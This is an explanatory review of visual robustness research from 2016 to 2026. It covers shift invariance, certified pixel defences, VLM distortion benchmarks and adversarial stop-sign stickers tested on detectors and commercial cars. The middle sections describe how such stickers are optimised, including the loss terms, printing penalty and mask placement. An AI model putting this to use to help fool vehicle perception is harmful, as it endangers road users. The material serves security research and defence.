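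Models did better when they started with an encoder that had already gone through adversarial training on a very large set of pictures and captions. Under strong attacks, their accuracy on questions about pictures was 11.7% higher on average than with earlier methods that only swapped in a protected encoder. Further adversarial training of the whole model added another 4.3%.

Malik and colleagues also found a defence that needs much less computation: altering each picture at random before the model receives it. This raised an unprotected model's scores under attack from near zero to about the level of the protected models. However, the attacker in that test had the model's weights but did not know about the random alterations. An attacker who knew about them could search for changes that survive them, and new defences against adversarial examples have often failed quickly for similar reasons.

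### Blurring inside the network

A network can miss a detail when it shrinks its maps by keeping only every second value. In *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (2019), Zhang splits max pooling into two steps and puts a small blur between them. This table extends one of the paper's examples, using a blur with weights of ¼, ½ and ¼ and assuming that the pattern repeats beyond both ends:

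| Step | Before the shift | After a shift of one place |
|---|---|---|
| Filter output | 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 |
| Ordinary max pooling | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Larger of each two neighbours, at every position | 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0 |
| Blur, then keep every second value | 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 |

When the picture shifts, the average value rises from 0.5 to 1 with ordinary pooling but stays at 0.75 with the blur, although the individual values still change.

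The change requires retraining the network. Azulay and Weiss report that it made CIFAR-10 networks much more stable but helped far less on ImageNet. For pictures unlike those in the training set, a one-pixel shift still had up to a 20% chance of changing the top label.

In *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020), Chaman and Dokmanic go further with a network that compares the sets of values it could keep and chooses the one with the largest values, so the choice moves with the picture. Labels stay exactly the same, but only for circular shifts, in which pixels that leave one side reappear on the other. This guarantee doesn't apply when a real camera turns, because the pixels that leave are replaced by a new part of the scene.

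### Shifts as a camera would make them

Shifman and Weiss used this more realistic kind of shift in their 2024 test of OpenCLIP, DINOv2 and other models. A random one-pixel shift changed OpenCLIP's label for 5.6% of pictures and DINOv2's for 2.4%, well below the rates for the worst one-pixel shift.

A large ConvNeXt trained only on ImageNet did slightly better than DINOv2, changing its label for 5.7% of pictures after the worst shift, compared with 6.6% for DINOv2. OpenCLIP changed its label for 14.6%, but it may have been at a disadvantage because the researchers chose its labels by finding similar pictures, while most of the other models had a trained final layer.

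Their own repair needs no retraining. A program scores every possible crop of the picture by a fixed rule and passes only the highest-scoring crop to the classifier. The rule doesn't need to find the object. If the same crop scores highest before and after the shift, the classifier receives identical pixels and must give the same answer.

This allows a proof. If the winning crop is equally likely to be anywhere in an n by n picture, and crops are k pixels wide, the chance that some shift of up to s pixels changes the answer is at most

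1 − ((n − k + 1 − 2s) / (n − k + 1 + 2s))²

For n = 224, k = 140 and s = 1, this is 1 − (83/87)², or 9%. The measured results were better, because a classifier often gives the same label to two different crops:

| Model | Accuracy | Label changed by some one-pixel shift | Accuracy with crop selection | Label changed with crop selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP | 69.3% | 14.6% | 65.8% | 2.2% |
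| DINOv2 | 84.1% | 6.6% | 82.4% | 1.2% |
| ConvNeXt, small | 78.3% | 10.2% | 72.9% | 2.1% |
| ConvNeXt, large | 83.5% | 5.7% | 78.9% | 1.5% |

The paper puts the loss of accuracy at about 1%, which is close for DINOv2, but the two ConvNeXt models lost about five points. The guarantee also weakens quickly for larger shifts.

### Proofs against few-pixel changes

A proof can show that no harmful pixel exists, whereas a search might miss one. One method, randomized ablation, keeps 75 randomly chosen pixels of a 32 by 32 picture, blanks the other 949 and classifies the result. It repeats this many times and returns the most common label.

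A changed pixel can affect only the votes in which the program happens to keep it, which is 75/1,024, or 7.3% of them. If "horse" has 60% of the votes, it will still have at least 52.7% after any change to any one pixel, so the label can't change. With r changed pixels, the share of votes at risk is

1 − C(1024 − r, 75) / C(1024, 75)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b pixels from a.

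| Pixels changed | Votes at risk | Share of votes that guarantees the label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.3% | over 57.3% |
| 3 | 20.4% | over 70.4% |
| 5 | 31.7% | over 81.7% |
| 9 | 49.7% | over 99.7% |
| 10 | 53.4% | no guarantee |

The network has to recognise objects with 93% of the picture missing, so it gets more pictures wrong. It is also slower, because each answer takes many runs. Keeping fewer pixels would protect against changes to more pixels but make recognition even harder. The program samples the votes instead of counting every possible one, so the guarantee holds with very high probability rather than certainty. It guarantees only that the label stays the same, not that the label is correct. Blur and rotation change nearly every pixel, so proofs of this kind don't cover them.

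### People and newer models on unusual poses

Alcorn and colleagues had not tested whether people could recognise their overturned vehicles. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) tested both people and networks in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, using 3D models of 51 types of object, each on a blank background. They turned each object to 180 random angles and labelled the images with EfficientNet, the best open network at this task in an earlier comparison.

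From these pictures they chose, for each object, one rotated view that EfficientNet had recognised and, where possible, one that it had not. Adding an upright view of each object brought the total to 147 pictures: 51 upright, 51 rotated ones that EfficientNet got right and 45 that it got wrong. People and models chose between two labels for each picture, the correct one and a wrong one that EfficientNet had favoured.

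Twelve people saw each picture for 40 milliseconds, and another twelve saw each one for 150 milliseconds. A flickering pattern then interrupted further processing. The participants later saw the same pictures with no time limit and took about two seconds on average.

| | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
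| Five vision-only networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| SWAG, the best of the five | 100% | 70.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| SigLIP, a successor to CLIP | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2% | 45.8% |

Guessing between two choices gives 50%, so a network that recognised only a third of the objects and guessed the rest would score about 67.1%. The gap between Gemini 1.5 Flash and people with unlimited time, however, is about one picture.

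The researchers chose nearly half of the rotated pictures because a network had failed on them, which they note may be unfair to networks. The five vision-only networks averaged 80.0% on the poses that EfficientNet had recognised and 54.2% on the others. In the earlier comparison, EfficientNet had failed on only 14.5% of random poses. Weighting the two groups accordingly gives 0.855 × 80.0 + 0.145 × 54.2, or about 76%, which is probably a better estimate for random poses than 67.1%. It is still far below the human result of nearly 100% for both groups.

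The five networks scored between 91.1% and 100% when Ollikka and colleagues turned the objects by only ten degrees from their usual poses, so the objects' artificial appearance doesn't explain the errors.

People's results under time limits suggest that they need extra processing for unusual views, perhaps because signals pass back and forth between areas of the brain. A vision-only network does the same amount of work for every image. But even after a brief glimpse, people made different mistakes from the networks. All five networks labelled a stretcher "matchstick", probably because of its thin legs, while most people recognised its overall structure. People did worse than the networks on a jellyfish shown for 40 milliseconds.

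Gemini's result has two possible explanations besides better vision. The 3D models were available online, so they could have been in Gemini's training data, and Google had published too little about that data to settle the question. Vision-language models, like people but unlike the vision-only networks, also received both labels with the picture and could use them to reinterpret it. GPT-4o and the Claude models had the same advantage and did much worse, so the labels can't fully explain Gemini's result.

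### Open vision-language models in 2026

The widest test of recent open-weight models is *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, March 2026), which covers 11 vision-language models with between 4 and 30 billion parameters. It applies 42 image changes at three strengths each, plus seven that are either on or off, such as mirroring, for a total of 133 settings. Most of its averages cover nine of the models.

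On MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about pictures, the nine models averaged 88% with unaltered pictures and about 41% with no picture. The pictures added about 47 points, so an alteration that lowered the score by 30 points removed nearly two thirds of that gain. On the second test, MMMU-Pro, the pictures added only 12 points. A small drop on MMMU-Pro is poor evidence of good vision, because a model can often answer the questions without the picture.

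These are the average losses on MMBench for two families of models, in percentage points:

| Change | Qwen3-VL, mild | Qwen3-VL, severe | InternVL3.5, mild | InternVL3.5, severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frosted-glass blur | 7.0 | 4.1 | 9.8 | 7.1 |
| Enlarging the picture | 2.3 | 28.7 | 3.8 | 30.6 |
| Elastic stretching | 0.8 | 25.3 | 0.8 | 26.3 |
| Zoom blur | 0.6 | 10.9 | 1.6 | 13.4 |
| Shot noise | 0.6 | 5.1 | 3.3 | 12.4 |
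| JPEG compression | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Most mild changes did little harm, and accuracy fell by no more than one point in 304 of 378 combinations of model and mild change. The main exception was mild glass blur, which reduced accuracy by 8.1 points on average. Enlarging did the most damage, lowering one model's accuracy by 34 points.

Saxena and colleagues conclude that how severe a distortion looks is a poor guide to how difficult it is for models, but they didn't test any people, and "mild" is only the name of a setting. Glass blur scrambles neighbouring pixels and then smooths the result. If only the smoothing increased with strength, as their settings suggest, the scrambling may have been most visible in the "mild" version, which would explain why the models did better on the severe one. It is also unclear why the models did worse on enlarged pictures, since enlarging doesn't by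 itself remove detail. The researchers suspect that it disturbs the small patches these models divide a picture into. The software that prepares very large pictures for a model could also be responsible.

Flipping the pictures upside down lowered scores by 10.3 points on average, more than 39 of the 42 severe changes did. The flip mirrored each picture top to bottom rather than rotating it, so any writing was mirrored too. Some of the lost points may not reflect errors, because flipping a picture changes the correct answer to a question about what is at the top, but the scoring kept the original answer. Inverting the colours, which lowered scores by 10.1 points, has the same problem.

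Ordinary blur and rotation were much less harmful. Defocus, Gaussian blur and rotations of up to 30 degrees were not among the five most damaging changes on MMBench for any of the nine models. For the largest Qwen model, the fifth-worst severe change lowered the score by 5.7 points, so none of these can have lowered it by more. Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, found that moderate Gaussian blur had a similarly small effect, with two compact open models each losing three points on 100 pictures that both had originally answered correctly.

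Larger models were not always more stable. The smallest and largest Qwen models each lost more than a tenth of their accuracy on 3.8% of the settings. Saxena and colleagues recommend training on resized, stretched and flipped pictures.

Another possible repair changes the encoder's output instead of the picture. In *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (2026), Parikh, Kannan and colleagues add noise to some of the lists of numbers that represent parts of a picture, and blank out others. They train the model to recover the original values while it learns to answer questions. Three open models became more accurate on pictures with corruptions like those in ImageNet-C, and the method adds computation only during training.

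### Closed models and blurred charts

Closed models have done badly on a harder task. *Losing the Plot* (Shin, Sampson and colleagues, September 2025) tested whether three of them could find the false statement about each of 100 complex charts. The last column counts the blurred charts for which a model asked for a clearer picture or pointed out the poor quality.

| Model | Original charts | Mild defocus | Severe defocus | Quality warnings, severe defocus |
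|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70% | 53% | 54% | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 76% | 62% | 51% | 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 72% | 50% | 11 |

Charts contain small print and thin lines, which blur can erase, so these losses don't show that the models would fail to recognise a blurred dog or bus. The researchers also didn't measure how well people could answer the same questions.

The scoring may also have counted warnings as errors, though a warning is a sensible response. If all 20 of GPT-4o's warnings counted as wrong answers, it got 54 of the other 80 charts right, or 68%, almost the same as its original score. The same calculation leaves Claude and Gemini at 56%, so warnings can't explain most of their losses. Under noise or low contrast, the models rarely gave a warning and often answered anyway. Three of the other severe results are identical for Claude and Gemini, including the number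 of warnings, possibly because of a copying error in the paper.

### How much of the problem remains

Ordinary blur is the problem closest to being solved. Training recovers most of the lost accuracy on photographs, and the open models of 2026 lose little accuracy under moderate defocus. Heavy blur on fine print will remain difficult for any model, because the picture no longer contains the information. Flat rotations of up to 30 degrees also cause far less trouble than in 2017. Abbas and Deny had already found that networks trained on rotated pictures handled flat rotations well, but the training did not carry over to objects turned in depth.

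Image classifiers now make fewer errors on unusual poses and after one-pixel shifts than they used to. The best evidence on poses is Gemini's near-human score, though there is doubt about its training data. Crop selection reduces the errors from shifts to one or two pictures in a hundred.

Much less is known about changes to a single pixel. Voting can protect a small classifier, though with major drawbacks. For newer designs, Morshed and colleagues had found almost no standard measurements as of October 2026.

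None of these studies covers the leading closed models of late 2026, and results from older or smaller models do not reliably predict how those models perform. Even among the models that Ollikka and colleagues tested in 2024, scores on the same rotated objects ranged from 45.8% to 97.7%.

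## 2016 to 2026: From misread images to vehicles on the road

In 2017 two groups reached opposite conclusions about altered stop signs. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, and a classifier labelled it "Speed Limit 45". In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) drove a car towards altered signs and found that an object detector nearly always recognised them. The groups tested different kinds of program with different alterations, and neither tested whether a vehicle would stop.

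### Stickers designed for many distances

Someone who changes one pixel in a digital picture knows exactly what the network will receive. A sticker on a road sign has to work from many distances and angles, in changing light, and in colours that a printer can produce. Eykholt and colleagues looked for a change δ that minimised the sum of three terms:

λ × size of (M × δ) + printing penalty + average loss for the label "Speed Limit 45"

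M is a mask, a grid with ones where stickers may go and zeros elsewhere, and λ sets how much the size of the change counts. The average covers photographs of the sign from different distances and angles, and copies that the program cropped, brightened or distorted. For each photograph, the program tilts and resizes the stickers to match the sign.

The printing penalty for a colour is the product of its distances from each colour the printer can produce. If a printer could produce only the grey levels 0 and 200, level 150 would have a penalty of 150 × 50 = 7,500, and level 200 would have a penalty of 0. To decide where to put the stickers, the researchers first let the program alter any part of the sign, while favouring changes limited to a few places. They then placed the mask over the areas where the changes were concentrated.

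They built two small classifiers, one for 17 types of US sign (91% accurate) and one for German signs plus the US stop sign (95.7% accurate). They photographed the altered signs from 15 positions, 5 to 40 feet away (1.5 to 12 m). They also filmed signs with a phone from a car approaching at up to 20 miles per hour.

| Alteration | Classifier | Success in still photographs | Success in video frames |
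|---|---|---|---|
| Poster over the whole sign | US signs | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers resembling abstract art | US signs | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti | US signs | 66.7% | – |
| Stickers resembling abstract art | German signs | 80% | 87.5% |

The classifier often had low confidence in its wrong answer. For the stop sign with abstract art stickers, its confidence in "Speed Limit 45" ranged from 0.37 to 0.79. In the photograph with the lowest score, "stop" was close behind at 0.31.

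The researchers also knew the weights of the network they were attacking and cropped the sign out of every picture by hand before classifying it, advantages a vandal might lack. When they cropped less precisely, the US classifier gave the intended wrong label in about 70% of cases and some wrong label in about 90%.

### A detector on a moving car

Lu and colleagues published their paper shortly before the sticker experiment, so they tested older ways of altering a picture. They photographed stop signs from a car and altered 100 of the pictures so that YOLO, an object detector, would miss the sign. They then printed the signs on office paper and photographed them again from two distances, equivalent to a few metres from a full-sized sign.

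| Printed sign | Detected at 0.5 m | Detected at 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65% | 28% |
| Altered in one step | 57% | 29% |
| Altered in many small steps | 29% | 27% |
| Altered by the method of Szegedy and colleagues | 34% | 33% |

At 0.5 m the most harmful alteration reduced detection by more than half, but at 1.5 m it made almost no difference. Lu and colleagues concluded that an alteration works only over a narrow range of distances. However, the detector missed 72% of the unaltered signs at 1.5 m, so the alterations had few detections left to prevent.

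For the road test, they fixed printed signs over a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen, running the detector on two frames a second. The detector labelled one altered sign "sports ball" in two frames and recognised it in the rest. They argued that a car taking a majority vote over recent frames would respond correctly. They also asked whether anyone could make an alteration that worked from most viewpoints, which is what the sticker method was designed to do.

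In October, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) replied to the sticker experiment in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. They ran two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the other group's pictures and videos. Both detectors found every altered sign in the published pictures. In the videos, they found the altered signs about as well as real ones, although the paper gives no detection rates.

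Lu and colleagues blamed the hand cropping. Once cropped and resized to 32 by 32 pixels, a sign looks much the same whether it was near or far. A detector has to draw its own box around the sign, and the box is rarely exact, so the sticker pattern reaches the network shifted and rescaled. The sign's surroundings also affect the result.

These are good reasons to doubt that an attack that works on a classifier will also work on a detector. But Eykholt and colleagues had computed their stickers for two classifiers, so the stickers' failure on YOLO is weak evidence that stickers designed for YOLO would fail too. Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had yet shown such an attack on a detector.

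### Signs that detectors missed

Two months later, three of the same four researchers produced one. Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, adjusted a pattern to lower Faster R-CNN's average stop sign score over frames from 12 videos. When they added their patterns to new videos digitally, the detector missed nearly every sign. Printed versions were much less effective:

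| Printed pattern | Altered sign detected | Ordinary sign nearby detected |
|---|---|---|
| First | 121 of 185 frames (65%) | 109 of 187 (58%) |
| Second | 86 of 201 (43%) | 77 of 159 (48%) |
| Third, the most extreme | 78 of 209 (37%) | 151 of 205 (74%) |

Only the third pattern clearly worked, and it changed the sign's appearance drastically. The ordinary sign was smaller than the altered one, which probably made it harder to detect, so the comparison may understate the effect of the patterns. Attempts to confine the changes to a small part of the sign mostly failed.

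Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, managed it with two rectangular stickers. YOLO v2 divides a picture into 19 by 19 cells and proposes five boxes for each, or 1,805 in total. The new search lowered the highest stop sign probability in any of these boxes, while the program placed the sign at random positions and angles. The search also favoured smooth patterns, which remain visible from further away. These are the shares of video frames in which the detector missed the sign:

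| Alteration | YOLO v2, indoors | YOLO v2, outdoors | Faster R-CNN, indoors | Faster R-CNN, outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poster | 85.6% | 72.5% | 85.9% | 40.2% |
| Two stickers | 85.0% | 63.5% | 58.9% | 18.9% |

The researchers designed the patterns for YOLO v2, so the last two columns show how well the patterns worked on a different detector. Outdoors, Faster R-CNN missed the sign with stickers in fewer than a fifth of the frames. The paper gives no miss rate for an unaltered sign filmed in the same way, so the detector may have missed the sign in some of those frames even without the stickers.

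Filming began only 30 feet (9 m) from the sign. A car at 50 km/h needs about 14 m to stop even under hard braking, so it would have to recognise the sign before reaching the distances tested. Eykholt and colleagues acknowledged that they had tested only a detector and that the effect on a complete driving system was still unknown.

By then both groups had shown that altered signs could defeat detectors. *ShapeShifter* (2018), another attack on Faster R-CNN, used changes that a person would probably notice but not be misled by. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) questioned whether anyone would bother, because putting a bag over a sign or knocking it down takes less skill. Signs also blow over, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing signs anyway. The stickers therefore add less danger than their success rates suggest.

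### Ten frames and one dirty lens

Voting over frames, as Lu and colleagues proposed, helps only if the detector does not fail on all the frames together. If a detector misses a sign in one frame out of ten, and the misses are independent, the chance of missing it in ten frames in a row is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If all the misses instead come from a dirty lens that hides the sign throughout one approach in ten, the chance of ten misses in a row is one in ten.

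Even a rare shared cause of misses makes a large difference. In the middle row of this table, dirt hides the sign for the entire approach in 1% of approaches, and independent misses account for the rest of the 10% average miss rate.

| Cause of the misses | Average miss rate per frame | Chance of ten misses in a row |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 10% | 1 in 10,000,000,000 |
| Dirt on 1% of approaches, the rest independent | 10% | about 1 in 100 |
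| Dirt on 10% of approaches | 10% | 1 in 10 |

A test that reports only the average miss rate per frame doesn't distinguish these three cases, although their risks differ by a factor of up to a billion. Real frames are also far from independent. At 30 frames a second, a car travelling at 50 km/h moves less than half a metre between frames, so the picture hardly changes.

The error rate also depends on how the system combines frames. If the detector misses a sign in 10% of frames and its errors are independent, a system that accepts a sign after one sighting in ten frames will miss a real sign one time in ten billion. A system that rejects signs missed in six or more of the ten frames will do so about once in 6,800. But accepting a single sighting makes false signs more likely. If the detector reports a nonexistent sign in 1% of frames, it will do so at least once in ten frames about 10% of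 the time.

Stickers can also cause errors in successive frames, because they stay on the sign as the vehicle approaches. *Weighted Average Precision* (2020) found that tracking objects from frame to frame made attacks harder, but that carefully designed attacks still worked.

In June 2026, Mishra, Tailor and Lone measured how much combining frames can recover with recent sign readers. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, they moved three existing systems from separate photographs to continuous video. The systems' scores fell by 20 to 30 points on mAP@50, a measure of detection in which a box must overlap the true one by at least half. Motion blur, brief obstructions and changing light make video harder than selected photographs.

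Their own system follows each sign and remembers its last five classifications. Once a label has appeared often enough and with enough confidence, the system locks it and changes it only after strong evidence to the contrary. This raised classification accuracy by 10.58 points compared with treating each frame separately. That gain and the earlier loss are on different scales, so one can't be subtracted from the other. Locking also makes a wrong label harder to correct once it passes the threshold.

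Maps and other sensors can help when every camera frame fails. If a stored map records a stop sign at a junction, a car can stop there even when its camera doesn't detect the sign. But a map won't show a temporary sign put up that morning, or whether a school bus has just switched on its red lights. Lidar can find a flat, reflective panel beside the road in the dark, but the camera is needed to read the number on it. Each extra source reduces the risk only from faults it doesn't share with the camera.

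### Haze, defocus and people on foot

Missing a person matters more than missing a sign, and maps can't show where people are walking. In *Putting Image Manipulations in Context*, Pezzementi, Tabor and colleagues (2018) tested several leading person detectors on altered pictures. They applied standard changes such as blur, and also simulated haze and defocus using pictures from a stereo camera, whose two lenses make it possible to estimate distance.

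Distance matters because haze hides far objects more than near ones. In the usual model, each pixel becomes

t × original brightness + (1 − t) × brightness of the haze, with t = e^(−βd)

where d is the distance and β is the density of the haze. Suppose β is 0.02 per metre and a person differs from the wall behind them by 80 brightness levels. The difference shrinks to 65 levels at 10 m, 29 at 50 m and 11 at 100 m. Adding the same grey veil to the whole picture would make near people too faint or distant ones too clear. Defocus also depends on distance, because a lens blurs objects more the further they are from the distance at which it is focused.

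Pezzementi and colleagues found that both the standard changes and the ones that used distance could make a detector's performance fall catastrophically, even when a person could barely perceive the change. In some cases, they could also predict a detector's performance under the realistic haze or defocus without the distance data, which would make testing cheaper.

These sharp failures occurred in detectors from 2018 and do not show how often a vehicle would miss a person. *Benchmarking robustness in object detection* reported in 2019 that, on average, standard detectors kept 30% to 60% of their original performance on corrupted images. Repainting the training images in other styles, as Geirhos and colleagues had done for classifiers, improved the results substantially.

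### Fewer missed signs in the rain

A much newer system, from August 2026, missed fewer signs in rain than in clear weather. Lazar, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving*, combined a camera with lidar and tested the system on more than 2,500 hours of driving. Their data come from over 60 countries and belong to the chip company Qualcomm, where the researchers work. The score is the share of signs that the system missed out of those that human annotators had marked:

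| Condition | Driving sequences | Signs missed |
|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 176,238 | 0.52% |
| Light rain | 26,898 | 0.38% |
| Moderate rain | 5,265 | 0.34% |
| Heavy rain | 1,271 | 0.44% |
| Heavy snow | 2,046 | 0.27% |
| Fog | 1,629 | 0.72% |
| Day | 145,412 | 0.67% |
| Night | 63,641 | 0.17% |
| Urban roads | 95,806 | 0.32% |
| Highways | 55,819 | 1.16% |

Lazar and colleagues attribute the good result in rain to slower driving. A sign stays in view longer when the car is moving slowly, so the system has more frames in which to find it. The same explanation fits the low rate on urban roads and the high rate on highways. At night, headlights also make reflective signs stand out against a dark background.

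The explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not compare rainy and dry driving at the same speed. Rainy sequences might also have included more city streets, where the system generally did better. Distant signs are harder to see in the dark, and any sign the annotators overlooked could not count as missed. Lazar and colleagues therefore treat the night figure as a lower bound, and the same problem could arise in heavy rain or snow.

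Fog had the highest miss rate of any weather. It reduces contrast in the camera's picture, and its droplets scatter the lidar's laser light, so both sensors get worse together. In other conditions, adding lidar helped, especially with small signs. A sign 200 m away covers only about 10 by 10 pixels. Lidar raised the average precision for small signs from 0.46 to 0.51, and for large signs from 0.89 to 0.90.

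The overall miss rate of 0.49% is much better than the system's results on individual frames. On a set of difficult scenes, the detector found 73% of the signs, and tracking raised this only to 74%. The overall miss rate is probably so much lower because it covers easier driving and counts a sign as found if the system detects it at any point during the approach.

Finding a sign is also easier than reading it, and this measure counts a sign as found even if the system mistakes 30 for 80. A separate part of the system classifies signs as readable or unreadable, and it correctly identified 93% of the readable ones.

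A recent system can still fail when several problems combine. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) describes experiments with an altered stop sign in bad conditions. In severe sun glare, the system did not reliably detect the sign within the distance needed to stop safely, and small changes in the sun's height had a large effect. The altered sign in heavy fog and low light was another extreme case. Because the experiments deliberately combined an attack with bad visibility, they show the system's limits but not how often a car would reach them.

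### Altered signs and cars on sale

How the sign readers in ordinary cars work is secret, so an attacker has to design stickers using a public model and hope that they also fool the car. In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), researchers used this approach to alter speed limit signs, which consistently misled one commercial car in real driving. The study does not establish how many other cars have the same weakness.

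Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four cars in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. The team, mostly from the University of California, Irvine, presented the results at a security conference in February 2025. The cars were 2023 or 2024 models from leading brands. The researchers agreed with the manufacturers not to say exactly which cars they tested, but named five candidates: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson.

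Two of the cars could recognise stop signs, three could recognise speed limit signs, and one of these could recognise both. The researchers tried to hide the signs from the cars with stickers made by three published methods, including the one by Eykholt and colleagues. They used two public detectors to design the stickers for each method, which gave 30 combinations of car, sign, method and detector. They did three drives for each combination and checked whether the car displayed the sign to the driver.

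The cars displayed every unaltered sign. Only two of the 30 combinations hid a sign. Both hid the stop sign from the same car on all three drives. One used the method of Eykholt and colleagues, so stickers derived from the 2017 ones did defeat a car on sale. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' tests on unfamiliar models.

Three drives are too few to rule out that the stickers sometimes work. If they worked 63% of the time, they would still fail on three independent drives in a row about 5% of the time. The cars also drove at only 5 miles per hour, in sunshine, on the roof of a car park. At that speed a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 m, compared with about 3 seconds at 35 miles per hour. The stickers might work more often at normal speeds because a car would have less time to detect the sign.

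### Cars that remember signs

Wang and colleagues found that three of the four cars keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed its location. They showed each parked car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the place where it had been. Those three still responded as if the sign were there. A fake sign therefore needs to be detected only once to affect such a car, while stickers meant to hide a real sign have to work for the whole approach.

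Suppose a car has m separate chances to memorise a sign, and an attack succeeds with probability x each time. If the chances are independent, stickers hide a real sign with probability x^m, and a fake sign gets into memory with probability 1 − (1 − x)^m. For x = 50%:

| Chances to memorise | Real sign stays hidden | Fake sign gets into memory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 75% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 96.9% |

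Real success rates vary with distance, so Wang and colleagues divide the approach into n equal stretches with success rates f₁ to fₙ. Let d be the length of the approach, v the car's speed and t the time it needs to memorise a sign. The chance of hiding the sign all the way is

(f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ)^(d / (n × v × t))

Wang and colleagues applied this to the method of Eykholt and colleagues, using a detector whose weights the attacker knew. Over six stretches of 5 m, starting with the one nearest the sign, the stickers hid the sign in 41.8%, 10.0%, 23.8%, 65.4%, 99.9% and 100% of frames. The average is 56.8%. For a car travelling at 30 miles per hour (13.4 m/s) that needs half a second to memorise a sign, however, the exponent is 0.75 and the result is only about 2.3%. Averaged over several speeds and memorising times, the result was 6.6%.

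Like the calculation of one in ten billion, the formula multiplies the success rates as if each stretch were independent. But the stickers, the light and the camera stay the same throughout the approach, so the true success rate could be well above 6.6%. For example, if stickers work completely on half of all approaches and not at all on the others, they hide the sign 50% of the time, however many chances the car has to recognise it.

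Memory also can't explain all the failed attacks on the real cars. All six combinations of stickers failed against the car that did not remember stop signs, and the only car that the stickers defeated had such a memory. Differences between the cars' hidden detectors and the public ones probably matter at least as much.

Wang and colleagues measured what appeared on the dashboard. In a car that only informs its driver, a stop sign hidden from the system is dangerous if the driver also misses it. The danger could be greater in a car that brakes or sets its speed according to the signs it reads.

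### Poor visibility and stopped school buses

Investigations of real driving cover the whole vehicle, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of a misread image. In October 2024 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration began investigating whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving could detect and respond properly to poor visibility from causes such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. Full Self-Driving is a driver assistance system that relies on cameras and requires a person to supervise it. The agency cited four crashes that happened in these conditions, including one that killed a pedestrian.

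This resembles the blur and haze experiments more closely than any sticker does. But opening an investigation doesn't establish a cause. A crash in glare could happen because the software failed to detect a person, detected the person too late, or didn't slow down enough when glare degraded the camera images. The supervising driver also had a chance to intervene.

In October 2025, the regulator opened another investigation, this time into Waymo's driverless taxis. A video from Atlanta had shown one driving around a stopped school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo said the lights and the arm had not been visible from the taxi's angle. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported at least 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses that school year, and Waymo issued a software recall in December 2025.

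The recall shows that the software behaved wrongly, but not that it failed to recognise a bus. In the Atlanta case, the taxi stopped and then drove on. It may have missed the signals entirely, lost track of them or applied the wrong rule. Inception-v3 made a plain recognition error when it labelled an overturned school bus "snowplow". The buses in the taxi incidents were upright and in full working order, and the hard part was working out what their lights and stop arms required of other traffic.

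### Context and crash rates

Mary Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University and a former safety adviser to the regulator, sees a deeper weakness behind such failures. In her 2021 paper *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, she argued that deep learning works from the bottom up, by finding patterns in data, while people also reason from the top down, using what they know about the world to fill in what they can't see. A driver who sees a bus stopped at the kerb in the afternoon may expect children to cross even if the bus hides them. Cummings concluded that systems without such top-down reasoning coped badly with uncertainty and were not mature enough for many uses in which errors can kill.

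The Waymo cases fit this argument, because passing a stopped school bus is an error about what a situation means. They don't prove it, since a missing rule or a timing fault in the software could produce the same behaviour. Her argument also doesn't imply that driverless cars crash more often than human drivers. People can reason from context, but they also get tired, drink, speed and look at their phones.

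Crash data provide the best evidence that brittleness does not prove danger. In a 2025 study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, Kusano and colleagues, mostly Waymo employees, compared the company's taxis with human drivers. The taxis had driven 56.7 million miles without a person at the wheel up to January 2025. They had 85% fewer crashes involving a suspected serious injury or death than the human benchmark. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 39% to 99%, because such crashes are rare. Crashes that injured pedestrians were 92% less frequent.

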